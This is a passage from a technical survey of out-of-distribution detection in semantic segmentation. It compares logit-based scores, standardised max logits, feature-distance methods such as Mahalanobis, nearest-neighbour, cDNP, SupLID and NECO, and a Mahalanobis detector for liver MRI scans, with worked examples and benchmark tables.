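| Log-sum-exp | 4.31 | 4.24 | B (lower value) |

The disagreement comes from the way each score treats the classes that did not win, as Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, point out. Let m be the largest logit and R the sum of the exponentials of all the others. Then

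maxₖ pₖ = exp(m) / (exp(m) + R)

log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ) = log(exp(m) + R)

R is 20.1 for pixel A and 14.8 for pixel B, while m is 4 for both. A larger R lowers the highest softmax probability, so with MSP the other classes count as evidence that the pixel is unknown. The same increase raises log-sum-exp, so with energy they count as evidence that it is known. MaxLogit ignores them. (Temperature matters as well: at T = 2, MSP would make B the more suspicious pixel.)

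Neither treatment is right in general, because a strong second class may mean either that the pixel lies between two familiar categories or that an unknown object resembles both, and we cannot tell which from the logits alone.

### Training does not fix the level of the logits

MaxLogit and energy depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. This is their advantage over MSP, but the usual training loss doesn't constrain that level. For a pixel of class y, the loss is −log p_y, which depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so adding the same constant to all the pixel's logits doesn't change the loss.

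Adding 1 to each of pixel B's logits gives (5, 3, 3). The probabilities are still 78.7%, 10.7% and 10.7%, but log-sum-exp rises from 4.24 to 5.24. Pixel A, at 4.31, is now more suspicious than pixel B by energy, and MaxLogit no longer ties them. Two networks could therefore have the same loss and predictions but rank these pixels in opposite order by energy.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, call this an extra degree of freedom in the logits. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes that the constant added to the logits can differ from one input to the next. Such differences can change the ranking of the scores, whereas a constant shared by every pixel would shift all scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

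Liu and colleagues argue that these scores work because training lowers the energy of known data as a by-product. Consider a pixel with logits of (0, 0, 0) whose correct class is the first. The slope of the loss is −2/3 for the correct logit and +1/3 for each of the others. A step of size 3 against the slope gives (2, −1, −1). The sum of the logits is still zero, but log-sum-exp has risen from 1.10 to 2.10, so the energy is lower. Such a step never raises the energy of a pixel whose correct class already has the highest logit.

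This makes the scores plausible but doesn't guarantee that they work. Real training changes weights that all pixels share, so it can also raise the logits of unknown objects. Because those objects do not appear in the loss, nothing in it keeps their logits low. An ordinary classifier's energy also need not track the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common such inputs are, although Liu and colleagues describe the two as theoretically aligned. Grathwohl and colleagues showed that log-sum-exp can represent a density, but they trained their networks with an additional objective to make it one.

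Some evidence suggests that the free level causes trouble in practice. In *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph. They added two penalties to the training loss, one on variation in the size of the logit vectors and one on variation in their sums. In one test, FPR95 fell from 73.2% to 25.6%. Their detector also averages the scores of neighbouring nodes, which spreads extreme values, so the penalties may help less in detectors without this averaging. The penalties require retraining, so a post-hoc method cannot use them.

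### Why object boundaries cause false alarms

False alarms are common along the borders between known objects because a boundary pixel's features depend on an image patch that covers both objects. Across the border from a building to the sky, the building logit falls and the sky logit rises, so at some point they are equal. There, MSP can be at most 50% and entropy is at least 0.69, even if both classes fit well. Pixel A has the typical pattern of a boundary pixel, with two classes close together and the third far behind. Of the scores in the table, only MSP gives it a more suspicious score than pixel B.

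MaxLogit is less sensitive to such ties. Hendrycks and colleagues saw fewer boundary alarms with it than with MSP and suggest this is due to a "hand-off", in which one class can take over from the other while the largest logit stays about the same. If building and sky both have a logit of 10 where they meet, the pixel gets the same anomaly score as one in the middle of a wall with a logit of 10. If both have dropped to 6, it gets a higher anomaly score. MaxLogit still produced many false alarms along boundaries, so the second case also occurs.

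These pixels matter because there are so many of them. A boundary running straight across an image 2,048 pixels wide has about 33,000 pixels within eight pixels of it, roughly 16 times as many as the 2,000-pixel obstacle in the earlier example.

In *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023) use another difference between boundary pixels and pixels on unknown objects. At a boundary, the largest logit may be fairly low, but the smallest is usually much lower because most classes are clearly wrong. On an unknown object, they expect all logits to be comparatively low, so they subtract the smallest logit from the largest and treat a small gap as a sign of an unknown object. The gap is 9 for pixel A and 2 for pixel B. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the gap, so this score also avoids the problem of the free level.

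In their tests on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the gap had an FPR95 of 5.7%, compared with 9.4% for MaxLogit and 8.4% for energy, though its AP was slightly lower. However, they had first fine-tuned the network's last layer with pasted unknown objects to keep the logits of such objects low, so the result doesn't show that the gap would help as much on an unmodified segmenter.

### Standardized max logits

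MaxLogit values are also not comparable between classes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, found that the largest logit has a different typical range for each predicted class. An unknown object that the network labels "road" can have a higher maximum logit than a real train labelled "train", so any single threshold that flags the object also flags the train.

Their method, SML, corrects for this with statistics from the training images. It groups all training pixels by the class that the network predicts and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the largest logit in each group. For a test pixel with predicted class c, the standardised value is

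S = (maxₖ ℓₖ − μ_c) / σ_c

and −S is the OOD score. For 19 classes, this requires storing only 38 numbers, and it changes neither the weights nor the predictions.

Suppose the largest logit averages 12 for road, with a standard deviation of 2, and 6 for train, with a standard deviation of 1. A dog pixel that the classifier labels road has a largest logit of 9, and a real train pixel has 6.5. MaxLogit treats the train pixel as more suspicious because its logit is lower. Standardisation gives S = −1.5 for the dog pixel and S = 0.5 for the train pixel, so the dog pixel becomes the more suspicious one.

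Standardisation removes offsets between classes, but not shifts that vary between pixels of the same predicted class. *TriScore* (2026) applies a similar correction to the energy score. It subtracts each class's average logit, measured on known data, before computing log-sum-exp.

SML then processes the score map in two steps. The first is iterative boundary suppression, which replaces scores near the border between two predicted classes with scores from further inside each region:

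1. Mark every pixel within eight pixels of a different predicted class as a boundary pixel.
2. Replace the value of a boundary pixel with the average of the non-boundary pixels in the 3 × 3 square around it.
3. Narrow the boundary width by two pixels and repeat, for four passes in total.

The passes start at the edge of the boundary zone and move inwards, gradually carrying values from the interior of the regions towards the border. The same rule applies to every border between predicted classes, including the outline of an unknown object that the network has labelled differently from its surroundings.

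The second step, dilated smoothing, replaces each value with a weighted average of 49 values on a 7 × 7 grid. The weights follow a Gaussian curve, so nearby points count most. "Dilated" means that the grid points are six pixels apart, so the grid spans 37 × 37 pixels. The smoothing removes isolated false alarms, but Jung and colleagues acknowledge that it may also remove very small obstacles. They say they chose the boundary width, the number of passes and the spacing empirically, so images with anomalies may have influenced these settings.

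On the hidden test set of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the complete method had an AP of 31.05% and an FPR95 of 21.52%, compared with 1.77% and 44.85% for the benchmark's MSP entry. The two entries appear to use slightly different networks, but these differ negligibly in segmentation quality. Jung and colleagues also compared variants with the same network on the 100 public images, which shows where the improvement comes from.

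| Variant | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Standardisation only | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Standardisation and boundary suppression | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| Standardisation and dilated smoothing | 36.0% | 15.7% |
| All three | 36.6% | 14.5% |

Standardisation accounts for 22.7 of the 23.6 percentage points by which FPR95 falls. It also adds 8.8 points of AP, and the two later steps together add another 8.9. Boundary suppression alone adds 4.0 points of AP but lowers FPR95 by only 0.9 points. On these images, therefore, differences between classes caused more of the false alarms at high recall than boundaries did.

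The two later steps help only after standardisation. When Jung and colleagues applied them to plain MaxLogit, AP fell by 1.5 points and FPR95 rose by 2.6. With MSP, AP rose by 1.1 points, but FPR95 rose by 3.2. They attribute the MaxLogit result to averaging neighbouring pixels, which mixes values from different classes even though the same value means different things in each.

They also measured how false alarms would affect segmentation. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the unknown pixels in the public Fishyscapes images, then applied it to ordinary Cityscapes images, where every flagged pixel loses its class label. Their measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between predicted and true pixels by their combined area for each class, then averages over classes. Without a detector, mIoU was 80.3%. It fell to 68.7% with SML. With MaxLogit and MSP it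 fell to 26.2% and 19.2%, which would make the segmenter nearly useless for its main task.

The gains from SML vary with the dataset and the network. On RoadAnomaly, whose photographs differ more from Cityscapes, SML reduced FPR95 from 64.9% to 49.7% but raised AP only from 24.4% to 25.8%. Zhang and colleagues list results on Fishyscapes Lost and Found for a second network, a DeepLabv3+ with a different encoder. With that network, SML had an AP of 22.7% and an FPR95 of 33.5%, compared with 14.6% and 42.2% for MaxLogit, a much smaller improvement than with the network of Jung and colleagues.

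### Five scores on one network

Udayangani and colleagues compared five output scores on a single DeepLabv3+ network, using the public images of five datasets. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, both in per cent.

| Score | SMIYC anomaly | SMIYC obstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 40.8 / 60.3 | 41.2 / 3.9 | 15.8 / 71.2 | 22.5 / 24.3 | 5.0 / 40.3 | 25.1 / 40.0 |
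| Entropy | 45.7 / 60.5 | 44.7 / 3.9 | 17.0 / 70.9 | 28.7 / 23.6 | 10.6 / 40.0 | 29.3 / 39.8 |
| MaxLogit | 46.0 / 67.5 | 39.7 / 4.5 | 19.1 / 70.3 | 40.5 / 18.2 | 14.9 / 42.2 | 32.0 / 40.5 |
| Energy | 45.4 / 67.5 | 34.5 / 4.5 | 19.5 / 70.2 | 41.7 / 17.8 | 16.1 / 41.8 | 31.4 / 40.3 |
| KL | 45.2 / 66.8 | 34.5 / 4.6 | 19.6 / 69.7 | 43.2 / 17.3 | 18.5 / 39.8 | 32.2 / 39.5 |

The paper cites Hendrycks and colleagues for the KL score but does not give its formula. The score cannot be the divergence of the prediction from the uniform distribution, because its results would then be identical to those for entropy.

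No score is best on every dataset and metric. KL has the highest AP and the lowest FPR95 on RoadAnomaly and both Fishyscapes sets, but its AP on the obstacle track is ten points below entropy's. MSP has by far the lowest average AP, yet it has the lowest FPR95 on the anomaly track. The public SMIYC sets are so small that a few photographs could account for some of these differences.

Average AP ranges from 25% to 32% depending on the score, but average FPR95 stays between 39.5% and 40.5%. FPR95 varies far more between datasets: with every score, it is below 5% on the obstacle track, where only the road area counts, and about 70% on RoadAnomaly. Changing the formula does not bring the false alarms on RoadAnomaly close to a usable level.

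The best formula also depends on the network. Shijo and colleagues compared three of the scores on image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found a different winner for each of these three networks:

| FPR95 | ResNet-50d | MobileNetV3 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.8% | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| MaxLogit | 80.3% | 66.4% | 47.9% |
| Energy | 86.1% | 64.3% | 48.7% |

For pixels A and B, the classes other than the top-scoring one are evidence for "unknown" in the first network and for "known" in the second, and are best left out in the third. Shijo and colleagues therefore decide how to use these classes separately for each network. They sort each image's logits by size and use artificial outliers made from the training data to find which ranks separate known from unknown. They then add the logits at those ranks to the largest logit or subtract them from it. Across all their ImageNet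 tests, this lowered FPR95 by 6.7 percentage points compared with MaxLogit.

The same dependence appears in segmentation when the network's training has favoured one score. Udayangani and colleagues also tested a segmenter retrained for OOD detection with RPL, a method that uses the energy score. On that network, energy and MaxLogit both averaged 84% AP. The KL score, which had the highest average on the ordinary network, averaged 53%.

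## Scores computed from internal features, and combined scores

The last layer discards some information when it turns a pixel's feature vector *z* into logits. With 304 features and 19 classes, *z* can change in at least 285 independent directions without changing any logit. An unknown object may differ from all the training data along those directions and still have ordinary logits. Feature-based scores therefore compare *z* itself with feature vectors from the training images.

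### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known score of this kind in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They worked with image classifiers and treated the feature vectors of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Every class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far features spread around their class mean in each direction. With the sign chosen so that higher means more likely unknown, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

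s = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose *z* has two entries that vary independently within each class, with variances of 9 and 1. A pixel three units from the closest mean along the first entry has a score of 3²/9 = 1, which is unremarkable. A pixel three units away along the second entry has a score of 3²/1 = 9, even though both pixels are the same Euclidean distance from the mean.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by a link with softmax. If the features of every class really are Gaussian with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives each class the logit

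ℓ_c = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) + log π_c

where π_c is the share of class c in the data. Multiplying this out produces the term −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which is the same for every class and therefore cancels in softmax. What remains has the form w_c · z + b_c, just like an ordinary last layer. The cancelled term reflects how far *z* lies from the origin. It is missing from the probabilities but present in the Mahalanobis distance, so a vector far from every class can have a confident prediction and still get a high OOD score. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a network with a softmax layer need not have Gaussian features.

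Sharing one covariance matrix also reduces the data needed. As *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains, a class with fewer training samples than feature dimensions has a rank-deficient covariance estimate, which has no inverse. Pooling the classes makes more samples available for the estimate.

The plain distance was only moderately successful in the original experiments. Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of house numbers, with a threshold that accepted 95% of known images. The distance detected 54.5% of the unknown images, compared with 32.5% for MSP and 86.6% for ODIN. It reached 92.3% after they added an ODIN-style perturbation of the image, which requires gradients, and 96.4% when they also combined several layers using fitted weights.

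Results also vary greatly between networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two ImageNet classifiers on the same unknown images. The more accurate classifier accepted 58.2% of them as known, and the other accepted 31.3%. In the more accurate network, feature vector lengths varied far more than a shared Gaussian shape allows. Long vectors tended to get high OOD scores and short ones low scores, whether or not the image was known. Even a plain black image could be accepted as known, because it causes little activation and so has a short feature vector.

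Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance, which consistently improved detection across 44 image classifiers. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies this normalisation to tissue image segmentation, but measures the distance only to the mean of the predicted class. *MahaVar* (2026) instead adds the variance of the distances to all class means, because known images tend to lie much closer to one class than to any other.

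### Nearest-neighbour distance

A nearest-neighbour score needs no assumption about the shape of the classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) stores the normalised feature vector of every training image. The score of a new image is the Euclidean distance from its normalised vector to the k-th closest stored one. If the closest vectors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 away and k is 3, the score is 0.5. The paper uses k = 50 for CIFAR-10. It avoids the Mahalanobis distance partly because the network's features had failed a statistical test for Gaussian shape.

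On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted an average of 29.2% of unknown images at a threshold that accepted 95% of known ones. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 37.9% and energy 38.0%. Which score did better depended on the dataset. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 9.2% of house-number images, compared with 28.0% for the nearest-neighbour score, but it accepted 67.7% of one set of scene photographs, compared with 18.5%.

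### Why segmentation makes this harder

Image classification uses one feature vector per image, so CIFAR-10 has 50,000 reference vectors, whereas segmentation uses one per pixel. The 2,975 Cityscapes training images contain about 6.2 billion pixels, and storing a 304-number vector for each, at four bytes per number, would take 7.6 terabytes. Comparing every pixel of one new image with all of these vectors would require about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ distance calculations.

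The Mahalanobis distance avoids this computation by summarising each class with a single mean. It needs 19 distances per pixel, or about 40 million per image. But a single Gaussian is a crude description of a class such as "building", which includes glass towers, brick houses and petrol stations. A nearest-neighbour score can represent this variety if a much smaller reference set still covers it.

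A pixel's features also depend on its surroundings, so the features of an obstacle partly reflect the road around it. This is one reason to doubt that a distance score designed for photographs of single objects will work on a street scene.

### How cDNP builds its reference set and score

Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, showed that nearest-neighbour detection can nevertheless work well in driving scenes. Their method, combined Deep Neighbor Proximity (cDNP), has five steps:

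1. Run the training images through the segmenter and collect feature vectors from one layer of its encoder.
2. Keep 100,000 of these vectors. A greedy procedure, applied to each class separately, looks for a subset whose nearest-neighbour distances stay close to those of the full set.
3. For each feature vector of a new image, compute the average Euclidean distance to its three nearest reference vectors.
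4. Enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image.
5. Scale this distance and the energy score to a common range, then add them.

The encoder's coarse grid keeps the amount of computation manageable. For an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, the vision transformer in the experiments produces a grid of 80 by 45, which gives 3,600 feature vectors instead of 921,600. Comparing them with the reference set takes 360 million distance calculations. With enough reference vectors, choosing them at random worked almost as well as using the selection procedure. Detection was still improving at one million reference vectors, but using that many would require a lot of computation at inference.

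Galesso and colleagues scale the neighbour distance by dividing it by its maximum on the training set. They shift and divide the energy score so that its training values run from 0 to 1. If the largest training distance is 10 and the training energies range from −20 to 0, a pixel with a distance of 8 and an energy of −12 scores 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. A weakness is that the scale depends on the most extreme training values, so a few odd pixels can change the balance between the two parts.

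With a small transformer-based segmenter on RoadAnomaly, energy had an AP of 56.4% and an FPR95 of 34.5%. The neighbour distance alone reached 79.5% and 19.8%, and the sum 79.8% and 18.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the distance. On StreetHazards, adding energy even lowered AP, from 45.7% to 43.9%, though it also reduced false alarms. (Convolutional networks gained much less from the distance.)

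The choice of layer mattered more than adding energy. A transformer layer computes "query", "key" and "value" vectors, which determine how image patches exchange information, before it produces its output. In a larger version of the same network, the last layer's keys gave an AP of 85.4%, compared with 71.6% for its output. Normalisation did not help, unlike in image classifiers. Cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, gave an AP of 80.7%, compared with 85.8% for Euclidean distance on the unnormalised vectors.

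Galesso and colleagues made these comparisons on RoadAnomaly, so their headline AP of 85.6% on that dataset may be somewhat optimistic. cDNP reached an AP of 88.9% and an FPR95 of 11.4% on the hidden SMIYC anomaly track, but that track overlaps with RoadAnomaly. The hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found test is more independent. On that test, cDNP had an FPR95 of 8.9% and an AP of 62.2%, the highest AP in their comparison among methods that do not train on outliers.

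Small objects remain a weakness because each grid cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. On the SMIYC obstacle track, cDNP had an AP of 72.7%, compared with 81.5% for a method designed specifically for road obstacles. That method tries to repaint the road from its surroundings and looks for differences.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A more general problem for nearest-neighbour scores is that the distances from a point to its nearest and farthest neighbours can become almost equal as the number of dimensions grows. Galesso and colleagues found that distances in their networks remained informative, but one convolutional network worked better with shorter feature vectors. SupLID, by Udayangani and colleagues, uses how the distances grow from one neighbour to the next rather than their size.

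The quantity they measure is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). If points fill a flat surface evenly, doubling the radius of a circle around one of them captures four times as many points. In a solid volume, doubling the radius captures eight times as many. If the number of points rises from V₁ to V₂ as the radius grows from r₁ to r₂, the dimension is

d = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(r₂ / r₁)

which gives ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 for the surface and ln 8 / ln 2 = 3 for the volume. Feature vectors with 304 entries may lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions, and that number can differ from place to place.

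The formal definition replaces the count with F(r), the probability that another data point lies within distance r:

LID = lim (r → 0) r · F′(r) / F(r)

If F(r) is proportional to r^d, this expression equals d. Since nobody knows F exactly, SupLID estimates LID from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

LID ≈ −1 / [(1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]

Take four reference points at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, so the estimate is 1 / 0.592 ≈ 1.7. Now move the test point ten units further away, so that the distances become 11, 12, 13 and 14. The average logarithm is −0.117 and the estimate rises to 8.5. From far away, all neighbours are at nearly the same relative distance, which is why outliers tend to have a high LID. Multiplying all four distances by the same number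 would change nothing, because the formula uses only ratios. (Four neighbours are too few in practice, and the estimator typically needs about 100.)

### SupLID step by step

Computing LID for every pixel against every training pixel would take as much computation as an ordinary nearest-neighbour search. SupLID reduces both the number of vectors it scores and the number of training vectors it compares them with.

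The SLIC algorithm divides the image into **superpixels**, which are small patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A patch contains 200 pixels on average, so an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about 10,500 patches. Because the grouping doesn't use class labels, it can also follow the outline of an unknown object.

SupLID builds its reference set by putting the training images through the same process. It computes the LID of each superpixel's feature vector among those of its class, then keeps the 400 vectors per class with the lowest LID, which should be the most central examples. For 19 classes, the set has 7,600 vectors and takes up about 9 megabytes.

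SupLID then multiplies each reference vector by its own LID, so a vector with an LID of 5 ends up five times as far from the origin. This step reverses the usual reading of LID. Because the altered reference set no longer lies where known features lie, Udayangani and colleagues expect known superpixels to have a higher LID relative to it than unknown ones. They support this with an intuitive argument and experiments but do not derive it.

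**Multiplication.** For each superpixel of a new image, SupLID estimates the LID, D, from the superpixel's 400 nearest neighbours in the weighted set. It also averages a confidence score, normally log-sum-exp (the negative of the energy score), over the superpixel to get S. The product S · D is high for known regions, so SupLID uses its negative as the OOD score for every pixel in the superpixel.

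Suppose two superpixels both have S = 8, but D is 12 for the first and 6 for the second. Energy alone cannot separate them, but the products S × D are 96 and 48, so the second superpixel is more suspicious.

### Why the product needs a non-negative score

The multiplication works as intended only if S is never negative. Udayangani and colleagues define S as non-negative, but log-sum-exp can be negative. For example, logits of −6, −8 and −9 have a log-sum-exp of −5.8. Multiplying by D gives −70 when D = 12 and −35 when D = 6. The superpixel with the higher D therefore gets the lower score and looks more suspicious, when it should look more familiar.

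Positive values do not remove the difficulty entirely, because two networks with identical predictions can still produce different SupLID rankings. Suppose superpixel A has S = 8 and D = 10, and superpixel B has S = 10 and D = 7. The products are 80 and 70, so B is more suspicious. Subtracting 4 from every logit in the network changes neither the predictions nor the energy ranking, but it changes the products to 40 and 42, which makes A more suspicious.

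Before applying SupLID to a new segmenter, a user should therefore check the range of log-sum-exp on known images. Adding a constant can make the usual values positive, but the user must then choose the constant. The highest softmax probability avoids the problem because it is always positive, but it benefited less from SupLID in the experiments. Combining it with SupLID raised average AP from 25.1% to 38.7%, but also raised FPR95 from 40.0% to 42.3%.

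### Detection results for SupLID

Udayangani and colleagues compared SupLID with energy and three distance-based scores on the DeepLabv3+ network used in the earlier comparison of output scores. NNGuide, one of the three, multiplies an output score by a nearest-neighbour term. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, both in per cent.

| Score | SMIYC anomaly | SMIYC obstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Average |
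|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 45.4 / 67.5 | 34.5 / 4.5 | 19.5 / 70.2 | 41.7 / 17.8 | 16.1 / 41.8 | 31.4 / 40.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 27.7 / 77.6 | 0.4 / 93.3 | 17.1 / 88.1 | 33.1 / 20.3 | 2.9 / 39.4 | 16.3 / 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 39.4 / 69.4 | 1.0 / 63.8 | 17.0 / 82.2 | 8.3 / 35.5 | 2.5 / 21.6 | 13.6 / 54.5 |
| NNGuide | 49.5 / 53.4 | 11.0 / 18.4 | 19.1 / 71.8 | 31.6 / 20.0 | 10.7 / 30.2 | 24.4 / 38.7 |
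| SupLID | 59.5 / 44.6 | 69.0 / 2.3 | 30.3 / 52.5 | 43.3 / 17.2 | 24.9 / 50.1 | 45.4 / 33.3 |

SupLID has the highest AP on all five datasets. Its average AP is 45.40%, compared with 31.44% for energy, and its average FPR95 is 33.32%, compared with energy's 40.34%. On RoadAnomaly, it still flags more than half of the known pixels when it detects 95% of the unknown ones.

The poor results of the two plain distance scores should be read with some caution, because both used SupLID's superpixels and reference set, which contains only the most central examples of each class. A covariance matrix computed from such examples probably underestimates how much a class varies, and ordinary but less typical pixels will be far from their nearest neighbours in the set. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the two scores could perform with a reference set of their own.

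An ablation study separates the contributions of SupLID's parts. The figures are averages over the same five datasets.

| Variant | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per pixel | 31.4% | 40.3% |
| Energy averaged over superpixels | 33.9% | 40.1% |
| LID with weighted reference set, no energy | 37.5% | 50.2% |
| Energy with neighbour distance instead of LID | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| SupLID with random reference vectors | 43.0% | 35.5% |
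| Complete SupLID | 45.4% | 33.3% |

Using LID instead of the ordinary neighbour distance adds 5.7 points of AP and lowers FPR95 by 5.5 points. Selecting the reference vectors by LID matters less, since random vectors provide 11.6 of the 14.0 points of AP that SupLID gains over energy. The weighting raises the AP of LID used alone from 15.2% to 37.5%. On RoadAnomaly and the obstacle track, weighted LID without energy has a higher AP than the complete method, but it causes many more false alarms at 95% recall.

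Fishyscapes Lost and Found is the exception among the FPR95 results. Compared with energy alone, SupLID raises AP there from 16.05% to 24.91% but worsens FPR95 from 41.79% to 50.07%. Averaging energy over superpixels increases FPR95 to 45.16%, probably because many objects in this dataset are small and some superpixels mix obstacle pixels with the surrounding road. Multiplying by a second factor raises FPR95 further, whether that factor is LID or the ordinary neighbour distance. SupLID thus ranks many obstacle pixels higher, but moves the hardest ones further down among the known pixels. Energy would be the better score on this dataset for a system that must catch nearly every hazard.

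Udayangani and colleagues chose the number of neighbours and the number of reference vectors per class from twelve candidate values, and the superpixel size from ten. Their sensitivity tests on the ten public images of the SMIYC anomaly track showed stable performance unless the first two settings were very small. The official SMIYC test, whose labels are hidden, is a better check on the gains:

| Official SMIYC test | AP | FPR95 | Component F1 |
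|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track, energy | 33.7% | 73.0% | 6.6% |
| Anomaly track, SupLID | 55.8% | 35.5% | 16.3% |
| Obstacle track, energy | 24.8% | 15.5% | 11.8% |
| Obstacle track, SupLID | 59.8% | 11.7% | 33.0% |

SupLID therefore also improves on energy on unseen images, although the obstacle results are worse than on the public set. The low component F1 scores mean that it still misses or fragments many objects, or flags regions that contain none. SupLID's gains are generally smaller on networks retrained for OOD detection.

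### Energy-Aware NECO

*Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026) adds the two kinds of evidence instead of multiplying them. The geometric part builds on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in classifier training. The features of each class gather closely around their mean, and the class means form a regular arrangement. Features of known classes then vary mainly along a limited number of directions, so a feature that points elsewhere may be out-of-distribution.

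The method finds these directions by principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variation in a set of vectors. For a pixel with feature vector h, it subtracts the average feature μ and measures how much of the remaining length lies along the principal directions:

NECO = ‖P(h − μ)‖ / (‖h − μ‖ + ε)

P projects a vector onto the principal directions, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose features have three entries and known data varies along the first two. If h − μ is (3, 4, 0), the whole vector lies within the principal directions and the ratio is 1. If it is (3, 0, 4), the projection has length 3 and the vector has length 5, so the ratio is 0.6.

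Distance along the principal directions has no effect. A vector of (300, 400, 0) also has a ratio of 1, even if it lies far beyond all known data. In earlier experiments with image classifiers, the same group found that a purely geometric score missed some simple anomalies whose features stayed within the principal directions, so they added energy to catch them.

Since the ratio and log-sum-exp have different scales, the method standardises both. It subtracts the mean of each quantity on known validation images and divides by the standard deviation. The combined value, which is high for known pixels, is

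S = 0.6 · Z_NECO + 0.4 · Z_energy

and −S is the OOD score. Suppose the ratio averages 0.9 on known pixels with a standard deviation of 0.1, and log-sum-exp averages 12 with a standard deviation of 2. A pixel with a ratio of 0.6 and a log-sum-exp of 11 has standardised values of −3 and −0.5, so its OOD score is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0. Another pixel may have an ordinary ratio of 0.9 but a log-sum-exp of only 4. Its values are 0 and −4, which gives a score of 1.6. The ratio alone would have missed it.

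Standardisation also avoids SupLID's problem with the level of the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit in the network raises the validation mean by the same amount, and the subtraction removes it. Negative values cause no reversal in a sum. (A constant that differs from pixel to pixel would still affect the score.)

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on miniMUAD, a small subset of the driving dataset MUAD. They compared it with its two parts and with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks and uses the entropy of the result as its score.

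| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Energy-Aware NECO | 85.4% |
| Geometric ratio only | 82.8% |
| Energy only | 81.7% |
| Ensemble entropy | 81.2% |

The combination beats both of its parts with one run of one network, whereas the ensemble needs several networks. At very high recall, however, when both methods catch 98% of the unknown pixels, the ensemble raises fewer false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because energy gives some difficult known pixels very high OOD scores, while averaging over several networks smooths out such extremes.

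This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for SupLID. The experiments cover a single small dataset, with images reduced to 512 by 256 pixels, and the subset largely avoids extreme weather and lighting. The paper gives no AP, so the share of false alarms among flagged pixels is unknown. It describes the weight of 0.6 as an empirical choice but does not identify the images used to choose it. The same fitting procedure would work on other segmenters, but it is unknown whether 0.6 is a good weight for them.

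### Mahalanobis distance for whole liver scans

Feature distances can also flag an entire image when its segmentation is likely to be poor. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2023) did this for liver scans in *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*. They were concerned about automation bias, the tendency of clinicians to trust a system that is usually right. A warning on a scan could prompt clinicians to check the liver outline more closely before it enters a radiotherapy plan.

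Their network was a Swin UNETR, a transformer-based segmenter for three-dimensional images, trained on 337 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. They took features from its bottleneck, the most compressed layer between encoder and decoder, and fitted a single Gaussian to the features of all the training scans. A test scan's OOD score was the Mahalanobis distance of its features from that Gaussian.

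They also defined OOD differently, counting a scan as OOD if the Dice coefficient between the network's outline and the correct one was below 95%. The Dice coefficient measures overlap as twice the shared volume of two outlines divided by the sum of their volumes. Under this definition of OOD, the detector had to predict poor segmentation rather than find unknown objects, and 14 of the 27 test scans were OOD.

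The distance on the original features did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 51%. Each scan had 98,304 feature values, so the covariance matrix had almost 10 billion entries, and its inverse took up 75.5 gigabytes. The matrix could not have full rank because there were only 337 training scans. The distances also suggest this, since they averaged about 1,200 on training scans and about 1.5 billion on test scans, whether the segmentation was good or not.

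Woodland and colleagues solved most of this by using PCA to reduce each scan to two numbers, which raised the AUROC to 90%. But they tried eight different numbers of components and reported the best result on the same 27 scans, so performance on new scans could be lower.

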